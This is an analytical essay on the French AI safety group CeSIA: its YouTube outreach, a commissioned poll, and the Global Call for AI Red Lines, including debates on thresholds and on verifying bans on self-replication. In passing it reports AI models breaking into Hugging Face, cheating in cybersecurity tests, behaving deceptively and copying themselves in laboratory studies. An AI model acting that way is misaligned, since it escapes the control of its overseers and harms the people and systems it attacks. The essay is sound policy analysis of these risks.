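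The comparison is a good argument for independent checks, but it is less helpful for deciding what they should measure. Aircraft engineers can calculate how often many components will fail, but there is no accepted way to calculate the chance that a new AI model will cause a disaster. LeCun's point about understanding the machine first still applies, and it explains why CeSIA's work with the OECD on numerical thresholds, though useful, is difficult.

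In the same newsletter, CeSIA answered people who blame European regulation for slow AI adoption and Europe's lag in the field. It pointed out that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, and that the AI Act did not exist when ChatGPT came out. The second point is a strong argument that the Act did not start the lag.

CeSIA went too far, however, when it added that the regulation "imposes nothing on users" and that its obligations affect only a handful of leading providers. That is roughly true of the strictest rules for general-purpose models, but the AI Act also places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems, and France wanted these organisations to remain responsible for AI literacy. France Digitale's members therefore had reason to worry about compliance costs, even if few of them would ever build a model that CeSIA considers dangerous.

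### Macron's three priorities

By autumn 2026 the government's language had changed. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited researchers, practitioners and industry figures to a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée on 9 November. About 50 people took part in Paris or online, including heads of government and leaders of the main AI companies.

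Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that participants committed to improving independent public assessments of the most advanced models, and agreed on the need to share alerts about serious incidents more effectively and to hold developers accountable. Macron said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security".

Macron's priorities are close to what CeSIA had been promoting. Its spring poll had asked about compulsory independent audits, compulsory incident reporting, stronger legal liability for AI providers and international red lines. His list contains softer versions of the first three.

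Open Magazine does not mention CeSIA, and Macron had more obvious reasons to change tone. The incidents of 2026 had made the risks much easier to see, and many other organisations had proposed the same measures. CeSIA may have helped by making these ideas familiar to French officials before they were needed, but there is no public evidence that it did. Macron's list did not include the fourth measure, red lines, which CeSIA had campaigned for hardest.

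## Reaching the French public

CeSIA campaigns among the public partly to influence policymakers. In its launch announcement, CeSIA wrote that policymakers are often swayed by the concerns of their families, colleagues and communities.

CeSIA explains its approach most fully in *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, a 2025 funding request on Manifund. The team argued that much is already known about AI risks, and that the political bottleneck is spreading that knowledge. In its view, the best explainers mostly reach people who are already convinced. Building a large new audience takes a research organisation a lot of time, so the team preferred to help people who already had millions of followers and their trust.

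For this to work, the videos have to change what people think, and public opinion then has to change what officials do. CeSIA has good evidence that it reached a large audience, but much less evidence that either change followed.

### Twenty hours of advice to Ego

By late 2024, CeSIA had advised, worked with or given interviews to nine French YouTubers. Its first collaboration was with IA Mania, whose earlier videos had favoured faster AI development. About ten hours of advice led to a video with 25,000 views. The team found it harder than later work but was "quite satisfied" with the result.

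The most-watched video, by the YouTuber Ego, had more than three million views in a month and later passed four million. CeSIA's staff spent about 20 hours checking facts, refining arguments and suggesting angles. They also steered Ego away from a message they considered too gloomy. CeSIA told donors that raising concern was "clearly the objective", but that frightening people without offering solutions can leave them defensive or paralysed.

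CeSIA gives this advice for free, and the YouTubers keep control of their videos. CeSIA avoids production costs this way, but its team expected about one video in six to fall below its standards. The team also recognised that advertising rules can require creators to disclose expert help, and said the YouTubers had mentioned CeSIA in their video descriptions.

Other AI safety groups later paid for similar access to YouTubers' audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber brought 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow had 1.8 million. These figures support CeSIA's decision to use other people's audiences. Ego's video got more views than either, and no sponsorship fee was paid for it.

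CeSIA's share of the credit for the video's four million views is harder to estimate. CeSIA does not say whether Ego had already chosen the subject, and Ego, a popular YouTuber, would have had a large audience anyway. CeSIA may have contributed more to the video's accuracy and tone than to its reach.

The team asked donors for $18,000 to $36,000 to pay someone to work full-time for three to six months on repeating the success. They estimated that six months of work had a 50% chance of bringing more than two million views and a 10% chance of bringing more than ten million. These estimates were fairly cautious, since the team expected to put in about 900 hours and had spent only 100 on all their earlier YouTube work.

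They were less cautious about the cost, which they put at one cent per view. They compared this with an estimated four cents for Open Philanthropy's support of Kurzgesagt, a popular educational channel. The one-cent figure uses their average forecast of three to four million views, which is higher than the median because it includes a small chance of a huge success. At the median of two million, the cost would be nearly two cents per view. Both figures for CeSIA also cover only its advice, while Open Philanthropy's money helps to make the videos.

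The request closed on Manifund without raising any money. A donor, Anton Makiievskyi, then offered to fund it if CeSIA reopened the application, and CeSIA accepted.

### Three million views and "almost 10%"

At its launch, CeSIA said that Ego's video had reached "almost 10%" of French YouTube users, assuming that half the population watches YouTube. Half of France's roughly 68 million inhabitants is about 34 million people, and the video's three million views equal about 9% of that number. The calculation is right only if every view came from a different person in France.

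That is very unlikely. Some people watch a video twice or come back to finish it, and some of Ego's viewers must live in other French-speaking countries. If a quarter of the views were repeats and a fifth of the remaining viewers lived abroad, the video would have reached 1.8 million people in France, about 5% of the country's YouTube users. With the later total of four million views, the share would be about 7%. These figures would be higher if some people watched together on one screen, and the percentages would be lower if France had more YouTube users than assumed.

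YouTube shows channel owners roughly how many different people watched and where they live, so Ego could provide a much better estimate. Until then, "several per cent" is a reasonable description, and that is still a very large audience for 20 hours of advice.

Some viewers paid attention. Carolina Oliveira of ML4Good noted in a comment on the funding request that more than 300,000 people had liked the video, about 7.6% of its views. In another comment, Clément Dumas wrote that family members had asked questions about it, and that many students at a university talk on AI safety had already seen it and knew the basics of alignment. Both commenters supported CeSIA's request, and students who attend such talks are more interested in the subject than most.

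### The op-ed, television and the newsletter

Before the end of 2024, CeSIA also published an op-ed, supported by Yoshua Bengio, whose title translates as "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". So CeSIA was arguing for red lines in the French press well before its international campaign.

The results in broadcasting were more modest. After Ego's video came out, TF1, France's main television channel, asked CeSIA for an internal presentation, and an agency that produces television documentaries also got in touch. A presentation to TF1's staff might improve later coverage but would not reach the public directly. CeSIA's launch announcement lists no television or radio appearances under public outreach.

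The newsletter gives CeSIA full control of its message. Each issue begins with an essay in French, followed by short news items and an English translation. The items cover new AI capabilities, geopolitics, law and CeSIA's work. Another section, "Pièces à conviction" (exhibits in a court case), collects evidence of harm and danger.

In July 2026 CeSIA used this section to cover both loss of control and present misuse of AI. It reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and that the British AI Security Institute had found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises. It also covered the terrorist group Boko Haram's use of AI for propaganda and explosives, and chatbots that ended up telling American voters whom to choose.

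The essay in that issue blamed daily AI incidents on the lack of compulsory independent testing. That goes too far, because testing might catch a model that tries to escape but would not necessarily stop terrorists from using an ordinary chatbot to write propaganda.

CeSIA gave no subscriber numbers in the spring or July issues of its newsletter. People who subscribe are probably already interested in AI safety, so the newsletter is better suited to informing journalists, officials and supporters than to reaching an audience like Ego's.

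### What OpinionWay asked

In spring 2026, CeSIA published a survey it had commissioned from OpinionWay, a French polling company. The last column of the table shows the share of respondents that CeSIA did not account for in its article.

| Subject | Published result | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development in France and Europe | 8% accelerate; 42% slow strongly or pause temporarily | 50% |
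| Main priority for AI | 62% safety, rights and ethics; 21% performance and innovation | 17% |
| AI helping to design chemical or biological weapons | 78% worried | 22% |
| Losing control of some AI systems | 75% worried | 25% |
| International bans on AI uses and capabilities that threaten life or basic rights | nearly 80% in favour | just over 20% |

CeSIA's article does not give the sample size, the interview dates, or the full questions and answer options. OpinionWay can provide such details. Kelio's *L'intelligence artificielle et les ressources humaines en entreprise* (2026), a March survey, reports a sample of 1,071 adults with quotas for sex, age, occupation, type of town and region. If CeSIA's sample was about as large, its margin of error was around three percentage points, far too small to affect the main results.

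The missing answer options matter more, because half of the respondents wanted neither acceleration nor a strong slowdown or pause. They may have wanted to keep the present pace or slow down a little, or had no opinion. The published figures show that about five times as many people wanted a strong slowdown or a pause as wanted acceleration, but they do not establish CeSIA's claim that accelerated AI development unites everyone against it.

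Some of the subjects also make a particular answer more likely. Few people would defend AI uses that threaten human life. A choice between safety and innovation makes people rank two things many of them want. The questions about weapons and loss of control measure how many people worry when an interviewer raises the subject, but not how many think about it otherwise.

A commissioned poll can still be honest and accurate, because the pollster's reputation depends on proper sampling and the sponsor's opinions do not change people's answers. But the sponsor does influence which questions the pollster asks and which results come first. CeSIA could remove much of the doubt by publishing the full questionnaire and tables with its article.

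One poll also cannot show that CeSIA's outreach changed anyone's mind, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. It doesn't support the idea that public concern influences officials either. If most people want stricter rules and the government still chooses acceleration, as CeSIA complained, public opinion has had little effect so far. Perhaps few people care enough about AI for it to affect their vote, but none of the published results measure this.

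### How other surveys compare

Cluster17's *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a poll of 2,242 adults for the magazine Le Point, found that the French distrusted AI in April 2023, before CeSIA existed. Le Point had no obvious stake in the answer, so the poll gives independent support for the general direction of CeSIA's results. Its date also means that CeSIA and Ego cannot have created the distrust.

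A survey whose sponsors had different interests drew more positive answers. In May 2025, the pollster Toluna Harris Interactive questioned 1,025 people for Google and the public-affairs firm Euralia. Bencheliha and Mace (*Ce que la perception des Français dit de notre rapport collectif*, 2025) report that 60% expected AI to be good for business and 47% for society, with about one in seven undecided. Gérard, Reich and Riedler (*Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, 2025) report that people who did not use AI were particularly critical.

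This survey and the OpinionWay poll give very different impressions of French opinion, but they do not contradict each other. Someone can expect companies to benefit from AI and still want it to develop more slowly.

A public consultation by CIANum, a council that advises the government on AI and digital technology, suggests that many respondents saw no conflict between regulating AI and helping companies. When asked what the state should do, 58% chose education, 54% chose regulation and 54% chose support for businesses. Respondents could choose several answers. All 6,122 were volunteers, and CIANum's *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* reports that 45% were managers or senior professionals and only 0.4% were manual workers, so the percentages are a poor guide to the country as a whole.

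Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* draws a similar conclusion from a survey of several European countries, calling the public mood "a constructive mandate, not a backlash". This is consistent with OpinionWay's finding that half of respondents chose neither published position on the pace of AI.

### Present harms and distant risks

A common objection to CeSIA's message is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The critics below were responding to the wider argument about catastrophic risk, some of them before CeSIA existed.

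The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, represents the social side of this debate. *Here's what happens when you put a sociologist and a computer scientist* (Casilli, 2023) describes a video discussion for the news site Mediapart about the dangers of AI. Casilli used the discussion to draw attention to lost jobs and wider changes in the labour market, which affect people whether or not anyone loses control of an advanced system.

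Some technical researchers are also sceptical about the emphasis on extinction. In a presentation on AI, Thomas Schiex, a French AI researcher, lists bias, faked content, flattering chatbots and exaggerated claims about what AI can do. He also lists the destruction of humanity, and asks whether a super-AI or human stupidity would cause it.

*L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime*, an essay on the French technology forum LinuxFr, criticises YouTubers directly. The essayist considers a video by the channel The Flares well made, but objects that it leaves viewers with only two possible futures, hell or paradise. The essayist suspects that this comes from a religious tradition in which history ends with a final battle. This is a fair criticism of how some videos present the danger, though it does not show that the danger is unreal. CeSIA had tried to avoid the same problem when it advised Ego.

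*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is a more academic criticism of two well-known American predictions of catastrophe. El Louadi breaks them into an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence and a lethal failure of alignment, and tests each against events from 2023 to 2025. This is a good way to examine the argument, but the evidence is out of date because it predates the Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents of 2026.

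Those incidents gave French researchers something concrete to explain. In August 2026, the public research organisation CEA published *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?*, in which Cédric Gouy-Pailler, who runs an AI programme there, discusses what the break-in reveals about how these systems work.

French journalists have covered the warnings at length. In January 2026, the popular news YouTuber HugoDécrypte interviewed Bengio about catastrophic risk for over an hour, according to Stellar Moments' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The review Le Grand Continent published an annotated interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. The editors called the interview important but noted that a leading figure of the anti-democratic "Dark Enlightenment" movement had shared its argument. In September, the health-technology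 magazine DSIH published *Le Règlement IA est-il à la hauteur des risques dénoncés* (2026), an opinion piece in which the lawyer Marguerite Brac de La Perrière asked whether the AI Act was adequate for the dangers that the heads of AI companies now describe.

CeSIA also had to compete with a different, official account of the danger. In 2024, an expert commission told the French government that the country had to rise to the challenge of AI "or risk losing control of our future". The commission meant that France and Europe might fall behind the United States and China, whereas CeSIA uses almost the same words to mean people losing control of AI systems.

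CeSIA responds to the objection about distraction by campaigning on both kinds of harm. In its article on the poll, it cited non-consensual deepfakes, automated scams and damage to children's mental health as reasons for stricter rules. It also stressed that the French worry about present harms as well as weapons and loss of control. The measures it supports, such as independent audits and stronger legal liability, could help with all of these problems.

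Some other campaigners seem to agree. After the Paris summit, the organisers of a workshop asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten ways of governing AI. The organisations ranked legally binding red lines first and compulsory independent audits second (Renaissance Numérique, 2025). The sample was small, but the result suggests that an organisation does not have to choose between the two causes.

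The objection still has some force, because journalists, officials and donors have limited time and money. A programme that spends an hour on an interview about extinction cannot spend that hour on working conditions or biased software. The OpinionWay results cannot settle which risks should come first, because CeSIA published percentages for weapons and loss of control but not for present harms.

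## What the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. CeSIA started this Global Call for AI Red Lines and organised it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), also mentions 20 partner organisations.

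CeSIA had argued for red lines in its 2024 op-ed, but work on the call began after the Paris summit of February 2025. Some members of the team thought they could finish in ten days, but it took about seven months. Segerie, who led the project with Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, said that even his own, more realistic estimate had been far too short.

### Who signed

The organisers have published several totals for signatories and have not always described them the same way. The table compares the launch announcement with three later sources: CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a funding request from December 2025; CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, a job advertisement from spring 2026; and the campaign's website in mid-2026.

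| Date | People | Organisations | Prize winners | Former leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | 200+ | 70 | 10 Nobel | 9 "heads of state or ministers" |
| December 2025 | not given | 90+ | 12 Nobel | 10 "heads of state" |
| Spring 2026 | not given | not given | 12 Nobel | 11 "heads of state" |
| Mid-2026 | 300+ | 90+ | 15 Nobel or Turing | 11 "heads of state and ministers" |

CeSIA's claim of 10 or 11 former heads of state is wrong, because most of these people were ministers. The website shows three former presidents: Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru. Enrico Letta, as Armangau (2025) correctly reported at the launch, is a former prime minister of Italy, a head of government rather than of state. Six others held ministerial posts, including Yanis Varoufakis in Greece and Audrey Tang in Taiwan.

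The 12 Nobel laureates counted among the signatories include nine people on the website who won the prize themselves and three who had senior roles in organisations that won the Peace Prize. Of those three, Ahmet Üzümcü headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini worked on the UN's climate panel. The website explains this beside their names, but CeSIA gives its totals without the explanation. Three more signatories have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, which brings the total of Nobel and Turing laureates to 15.

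Several signatories help build the systems that the call would restrict. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, who runs information security at Anthropic. They signed as individuals, and their employers did not sign. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Some of the other organisations that signed are close to CeSIA, such as ML4Good, Apart Research and the YouTube channel The Flares.

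### A short text and a long FAQ

The signed text has four paragraphs and fewer than 200 words. It warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen many dangers, including engineered pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment. It says that some systems have already behaved deceptively and that many experts expect AI to become increasingly difficult to control. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

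The text does not define a red line or give an example of one. The FAQ on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It also states that its answers may not reflect the views of every signatory.

| Subject | Signed text | FAQ only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | "Clear and verifiable", but none named | Ten examples, which the campaign does not endorse |
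| Company commitments | Governments should build on them, enforce them and set shared thresholds | The 2024 Seoul commitments and individual companies' safety frameworks |
| National law | Not mentioned | Licences, compulsory audits and severe penalties |
| International oversight | "Robust enforcement mechanisms" | A treaty and an independent verification body |
| End of 2026 | Working red lines with enforcement | A UN resolution or ministerial statement that opens the way to treaty negotiations |

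As the last row shows, the signatories asked for a working agreement within 15 months, but under the FAQ's timetable, governments would only be starting negotiations by then. CeSIA's December funding request lists seven levels of success. The highest, a UN resolution that begins negotiations by the end of 2026, still falls well short of what the signatories demanded. In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

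An early deadline can still be useful because it signals urgency to diplomats. But judged by its signed text, the campaign will have failed unless governments meet the 15-month deadline, which the organisers themselves did not expect.

### Uses and behaviours

The FAQ divides its ten examples into AI uses, which are things people do with AI, and AI behaviours. Its examples of prohibited uses include:

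- handing over the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system
- using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens
- deploying AI that makes people believe they are talking to a human.

Under behaviours, the FAQ would prohibit:

- AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them
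- systems that help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

Segerie and Russell explained the distinction in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's policy blog that accompanied the launch. One of their examples was impersonation. A ban on the use would forbid a fraudster from using AI to imitate a real person's voice, while a ban on the behaviour would require developers to build systems that never pretend to be human, even when a user tells them to.

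The two kinds of ban also need different enforcement. Authorities can usually punish a prohibited use afterwards, as with other crimes. For prohibited behaviours, Segerie and Russell want developers to prove in advance that their systems comply, because a fine would not help once people have permanently lost control of an AI system.

The FAQ is less careful and confuses conduct with ability, describing behaviours as what AI systems "can do". A model might be able to copy itself but reliably refuse to. A red line against the ability would prohibit anyone from building that model, while a red line against the conduct would let a company build it with adequate safeguards. The second version is much closer to what AI companies already do. For example, the FAQ quotes OpenAI's policy of halting development above a critical level of hacking ability, but only until the company has specified sufficient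 safeguards.

Governments have so far agreed mainly on limits to how AI is used. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, and the United States and China agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. The FAQ relies on scientists for its red line on self-replication. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes a meeting in Beijing where Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao were among those who called for red lines. The red line on shutting systems down comes from guidelines supported by experts and civil society groups.

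Existing law offers limited help with these behaviours. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that national rules do not match the international debate well, which focuses on dangerous capabilities and on having developers show, before release, that a model lacks them.

According to the same study, the campaign's emphasis has changed. In workshops after the launch, the campaign found agreement on six subjects: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Mass surveillance is not among them, although the campaign still gives it as an example, and it is the example that the most governments have formally endorsed. Many of those governments use AI for surveillance anyway, which suggests that it is easier to get a government to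 endorse a principle than to follow it.

### From company promises to inspectors

The most concrete demand in the signed text is for "shared thresholds", based partly on companies' existing promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless they reduced it. Each company could choose its own level. Segerie argued that nothing stops a developer from setting the level too high or setting none, which puts more careful competitors at a disadvantage.

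In an example from CeSIA's funding request, one of OpenAI's thresholds was AI that makes AI research five times as fast, while Anthropic's equivalent was twice as fast. A tripling at both companies would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. CeSIA wanted to bring the companies' safety teams together to agree on common definitions and then get regulators to adopt them.

Only the FAQ describes the rest of the mechanism. A treaty would set the same rules everywhere, so companies could not move to a more lenient country. Governments would turn the treaty into national law, license advanced AI systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would develop standard audits and check compliance independently. According to the FAQ, the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help with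 this.

The comparison with the IAEA is useful mainly for showing what powers such a body would need. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and visit the plants that process it, but a company can copy a trained model onto other computers and leave little for an inspector to see. AI inspectors would therefore need access to data centres, training records and unreleased models. The network of safety institutes could supply people who know how to test models, but it has no authority to demand this access.

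AI researchers have similar doubts. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 of them, which included questions about red lines for AI that does AI research. One researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Others feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reporting, to fixed limits.

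David Manheim objects to red lines that nobody can enforce, comparing them to a low-water sign that officials move down whenever the reservoir falls below it. The organisers of the call agree that red lines need enforcement, so they included it in the signed text. But the text does not say who would enforce the red lines, and the signatories did not commit to the inspectors mentioned in the FAQ.

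### Why "extinction" is missing

Some people in the AI safety community were disappointed that the call did not mention human extinction. Segerie replied that the team had hesitated for a long time but left the word out because it would have kept most of the former heads of state and the organisations from signing. He said the team had also learned from early conversations with signatories that policymakers and the public found loss of "meaningful human control" more concrete.

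The text loses little by leaving out the word "extinction", though nobody can check how many people would have declined to sign if it had been included. In most of the ways AI might cause extinction, humans would lose control of it first, and the signed text clearly warns about loss of control. Governments can also write rules about keeping control of a system more easily than rules about a final outcome. The organisers were open about their concern, and Segerie and Russell wrote in their article that humanity should not have to accept a substantial risk of extinction because developers don't understand their own technology.

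### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka made a more serious criticism in an online discussion with Segerie soon after the launch. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a Californian non-profit that provides websites and event space for people working on AI safety. He said that he had kept reading, expecting to find a specific red line, and never found one. In his view, the organisers might as well have published a call for good AI governance. He thought the FAQ's definition did not help, because a prohibition on something AI does is just a law about AI, and even Sam Altman of OpenAI supports some laws about AI.

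Habryka thinks of a red line as a clear threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed. He could not find one in the FAQ's examples. People already used AI for surveillance and impersonation, and existing models arguably already helped with weapons of mass destruction. He invented three bad red lines, against AI that threatens many people's jobs, spreads inaccurate information, or uses scarce local water, and argued that they would not look out of place in the FAQ.

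His main worry was that if signatories had different prohibitions in mind, they would come into conflict as soon as someone had to choose the actual lines. He was lukewarm about the call at first, and by the end of the exchange he doubted it had been a good idea.

Segerie answered that the text was broad on purpose. He said a specific line would probably have been "suicidal" for the project, and that the wording has to come out of negotiations. Even the core team could not agree on the details, and he thought some of the proposed wordings would have done more harm than good. He also denied that the call was generic. It asks for an international agreement rather than a local law, for prohibitions rather than more testing, and for enforcement by a fixed date.

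Segerie is right on this last point. A country that only required AI companies to publish their test results would satisfy many demands for regulation, but not this one. His argument about the coalition is weaker. A sentence about keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands would probably have lost few signatures, because the United States and China had already accepted the principle. The red lines on AI capabilities, which matter most to CeSIA, are the ones that would have divided the signatories.

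Habryka's hypothetical red line about jobs also shows how few red lines the signed text rules out. The text lists mass unemployment among the risks of AI, so a ban on systems that replace many workers would arguably fit it. But none of the FAQ's ten examples concerns jobs, and there is no sign that the organisers want such a ban.

There is good evidence that the signatories did not all mean the same thing by signing. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, signed the same text as OpenAI's chief scientist. Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" and had a different view of what current models are doing, but signed because people had done too little about the risks. CeSIA can therefore cite the signatures as support for having red lines, but not for any particular one.

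Segerie accepted that readers might find the text vague or even evasive, and that the negotiations could be painful. He said the next step was to find concrete lines, and that he had run a workshop on this the same day. The FAQ has since become more precise in places. Its original example on hacking only prohibited the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. By mid-2026, the example specified, among other things, AI that carries out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure, and AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

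The example on weapons is still hard to apply. Russell and eight colleagues wrote in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* that advice on weapons of mass destruction is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and knowledge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that "meaningful uplift", the usual phrase for dangerous help with biological weapons, identifies the right risk but that regulators cannot enforce it consistently without numbers.

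### Thresholds by convention

Habryka also argued that AI abilities improve gradually, so there is no obvious point at which to draw a line. Segerie replied that other industries have the same problem and solve it by convention. Regulators of aircraft or nuclear plants, for example, can settle on a limit of a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and whether that limit is ten times higher or lower matters less than whether everyone observes it. He thought a treaty could state the principle and leave the exact thresholds to a technical body, which would update them as the science improved.

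The division of labour is sensible and has a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. The drafters call their own numerical thresholds guesses and suggest that such details could stay outside the main text.

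Segerie answers the objection about gradual progress by noting that speed limits and drinking ages are also somewhat arbitrary, yet they work. But a convention only sets the limit, and regulators would still need a way to calculate the risk, as with CeSIA's comparison to aircraft standards.

### A treaty without inspectors

The FAQ cites earlier treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s, to show that international red lines are possible. One reader called this a poor example. The convention had no verification system, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme and used genetic engineering to create new pathogens.

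Segerie said the team knew this history and had asked for verification and enforcement because of it. He offered to look into adding a caveat to the FAQ. In mid-2026 the FAQ still cited the convention without a caveat as proof that countries can cooperate despite distrust, although the convention proves only that hostile governments can sign a ban.

The organisers have added a better precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But that treaty took over a decade to negotiate, and its inspectors dealt with physical weapons that governments had declared. Another of the FAQ's examples, the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, is not legally binding. The objection to citing the Biological Weapons Convention therefore stands, but it applies to the FAQ rather than the call, and it makes the call's demand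 for verification more convincing.

### Self-replication as a test case

Negotiators would have to define what counts as crossing the FAQ's red line on AI systems that copy or improve themselves. Segerie and Russell consider self-replication one of the easier behaviours to define because it consists of identifiable actions. They contrast it with "power-seeking", which might include anything from persuasive writing to requesting more computing power for a harmless task.

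People quickly disagreed about the red line on self-replication. One reader worried that a ban would cover evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary candidate solutions to a problem. Another cited a December 2024 study whose title stated that existing AI systems had already crossed this line. Segerie replied that the study showed replication was possible in principle, but current systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. The study and Segerie can both be right, because a model that can copy itself in a laboratory test may still be unable to spread across other people's computers.

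A workable threshold would therefore have to describe an event, such as a model starting a working copy of itself, without a person's approval, on a computer that its operator does not control. This definition leaves out evolutionary algorithms and harmless backups. The rule would also have to specify which tools the model gets during testing, how well the surrounding computers are protected, and how many times the testers try.

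If a model fails to replicate itself in 100 attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate under those conditions is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the level Segerie mentioned, they would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Even then, they would learn little about how the model behaves in situations unlike the test, or when a user deliberately looks for a way around the safeguards. Segerie and Russell recognise this second problem and say that statistical testing alone is not enough.

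The timing of the tests is just as important. The FAQ's wording covers development as well as deployment, so the rule would apply during internal tests, when the Hugging Face break-in happened. The rule would also need a consequence, such as a halt to further training until an independent tester confirms that the developer has fixed the problem.

How much proof to demand is a harder political question. Segerie and Russell argue that the developers of many current language models probably cannot show that their models will stay within a red line, and that those developers should go back and design safer systems. Applied strictly, this rule could keep most of today's advanced models off the market. Someone who thinks the danger is great enough could reasonably support that, but it is hard to believe that every signatory at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic intended it. Habryka's fear of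 hidden disagreement is well founded here, even though replication is one of the clearest examples.

#### Self-improvement and superintelligence

None of the FAQ's examples prohibits superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, although the signed text begins with that possibility. One critic told Segerie that a ban on superintelligence was the most important line of all, since narrower bans might do little to restrain such a system. Segerie replied that regulators should stop the systems that would lead to superintelligence, which is the purpose of the self-improvement half of the line.

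That is a reasonable strategy, but the wording is too loose for it to work. AI companies already use AI to write code, evaluate models and help with training, so "significantly improving themselves" could describe ordinary work. The FAQ also prohibits this only "without explicit human authorization". A company could let AI do nearly all its research and have an employee approve each step, as the same critic pointed out. That would comply with the rule without slowing the models' improvement.

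OpenAI's threshold is more exact. It applies when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. An auditor could measure that, but waiting several months would leave little time to react. OpenAI therefore has a second, earlier trigger, a "superhuman" AI research scientist, which is much harder to test for.

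One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views* said that, in general, the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it follows the danger people worry about. Negotiators could respond by combining several measures, such as the speed of research, the share of it that AI does without help, and performance on long tasks. Crossing the lowest threshold would trigger an outside review instead of an immediate ban. That rule would be useful, but it would not fit the FAQ's definition of a red line as something not permitted under any circumstances.

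## How governments and the press received the call

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September 2025, in a speech at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week in New York. She urged governments to "define what AI should never be allowed to do", according to Wikipedia's article on the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Two days later Yoshua Bengio mentioned the call in a briefing to the UN Security Council. The campaign reached many diplomats and journalists within three days, but getting governments to act on it has been much harder.

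### What journalists took from the call

Segerie reported about 300 media mentions, including coverage by Le Monde, El País, the BBC, The New York Times and the news agencies AP and AFP. He did not explain how he counted. Many newspapers and websites reprint agency stories, so the 300 mentions could come from far fewer original articles.

The signed text names no red lines, so journalists had to find examples elsewhere. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* gave the examples of AI that impersonates people or copies itself. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with a data scientist, mentioned engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons, although the signed text does not refer to such weapons. Readers of different outlets could easily form different ideas of what the signatories wanted to ban.

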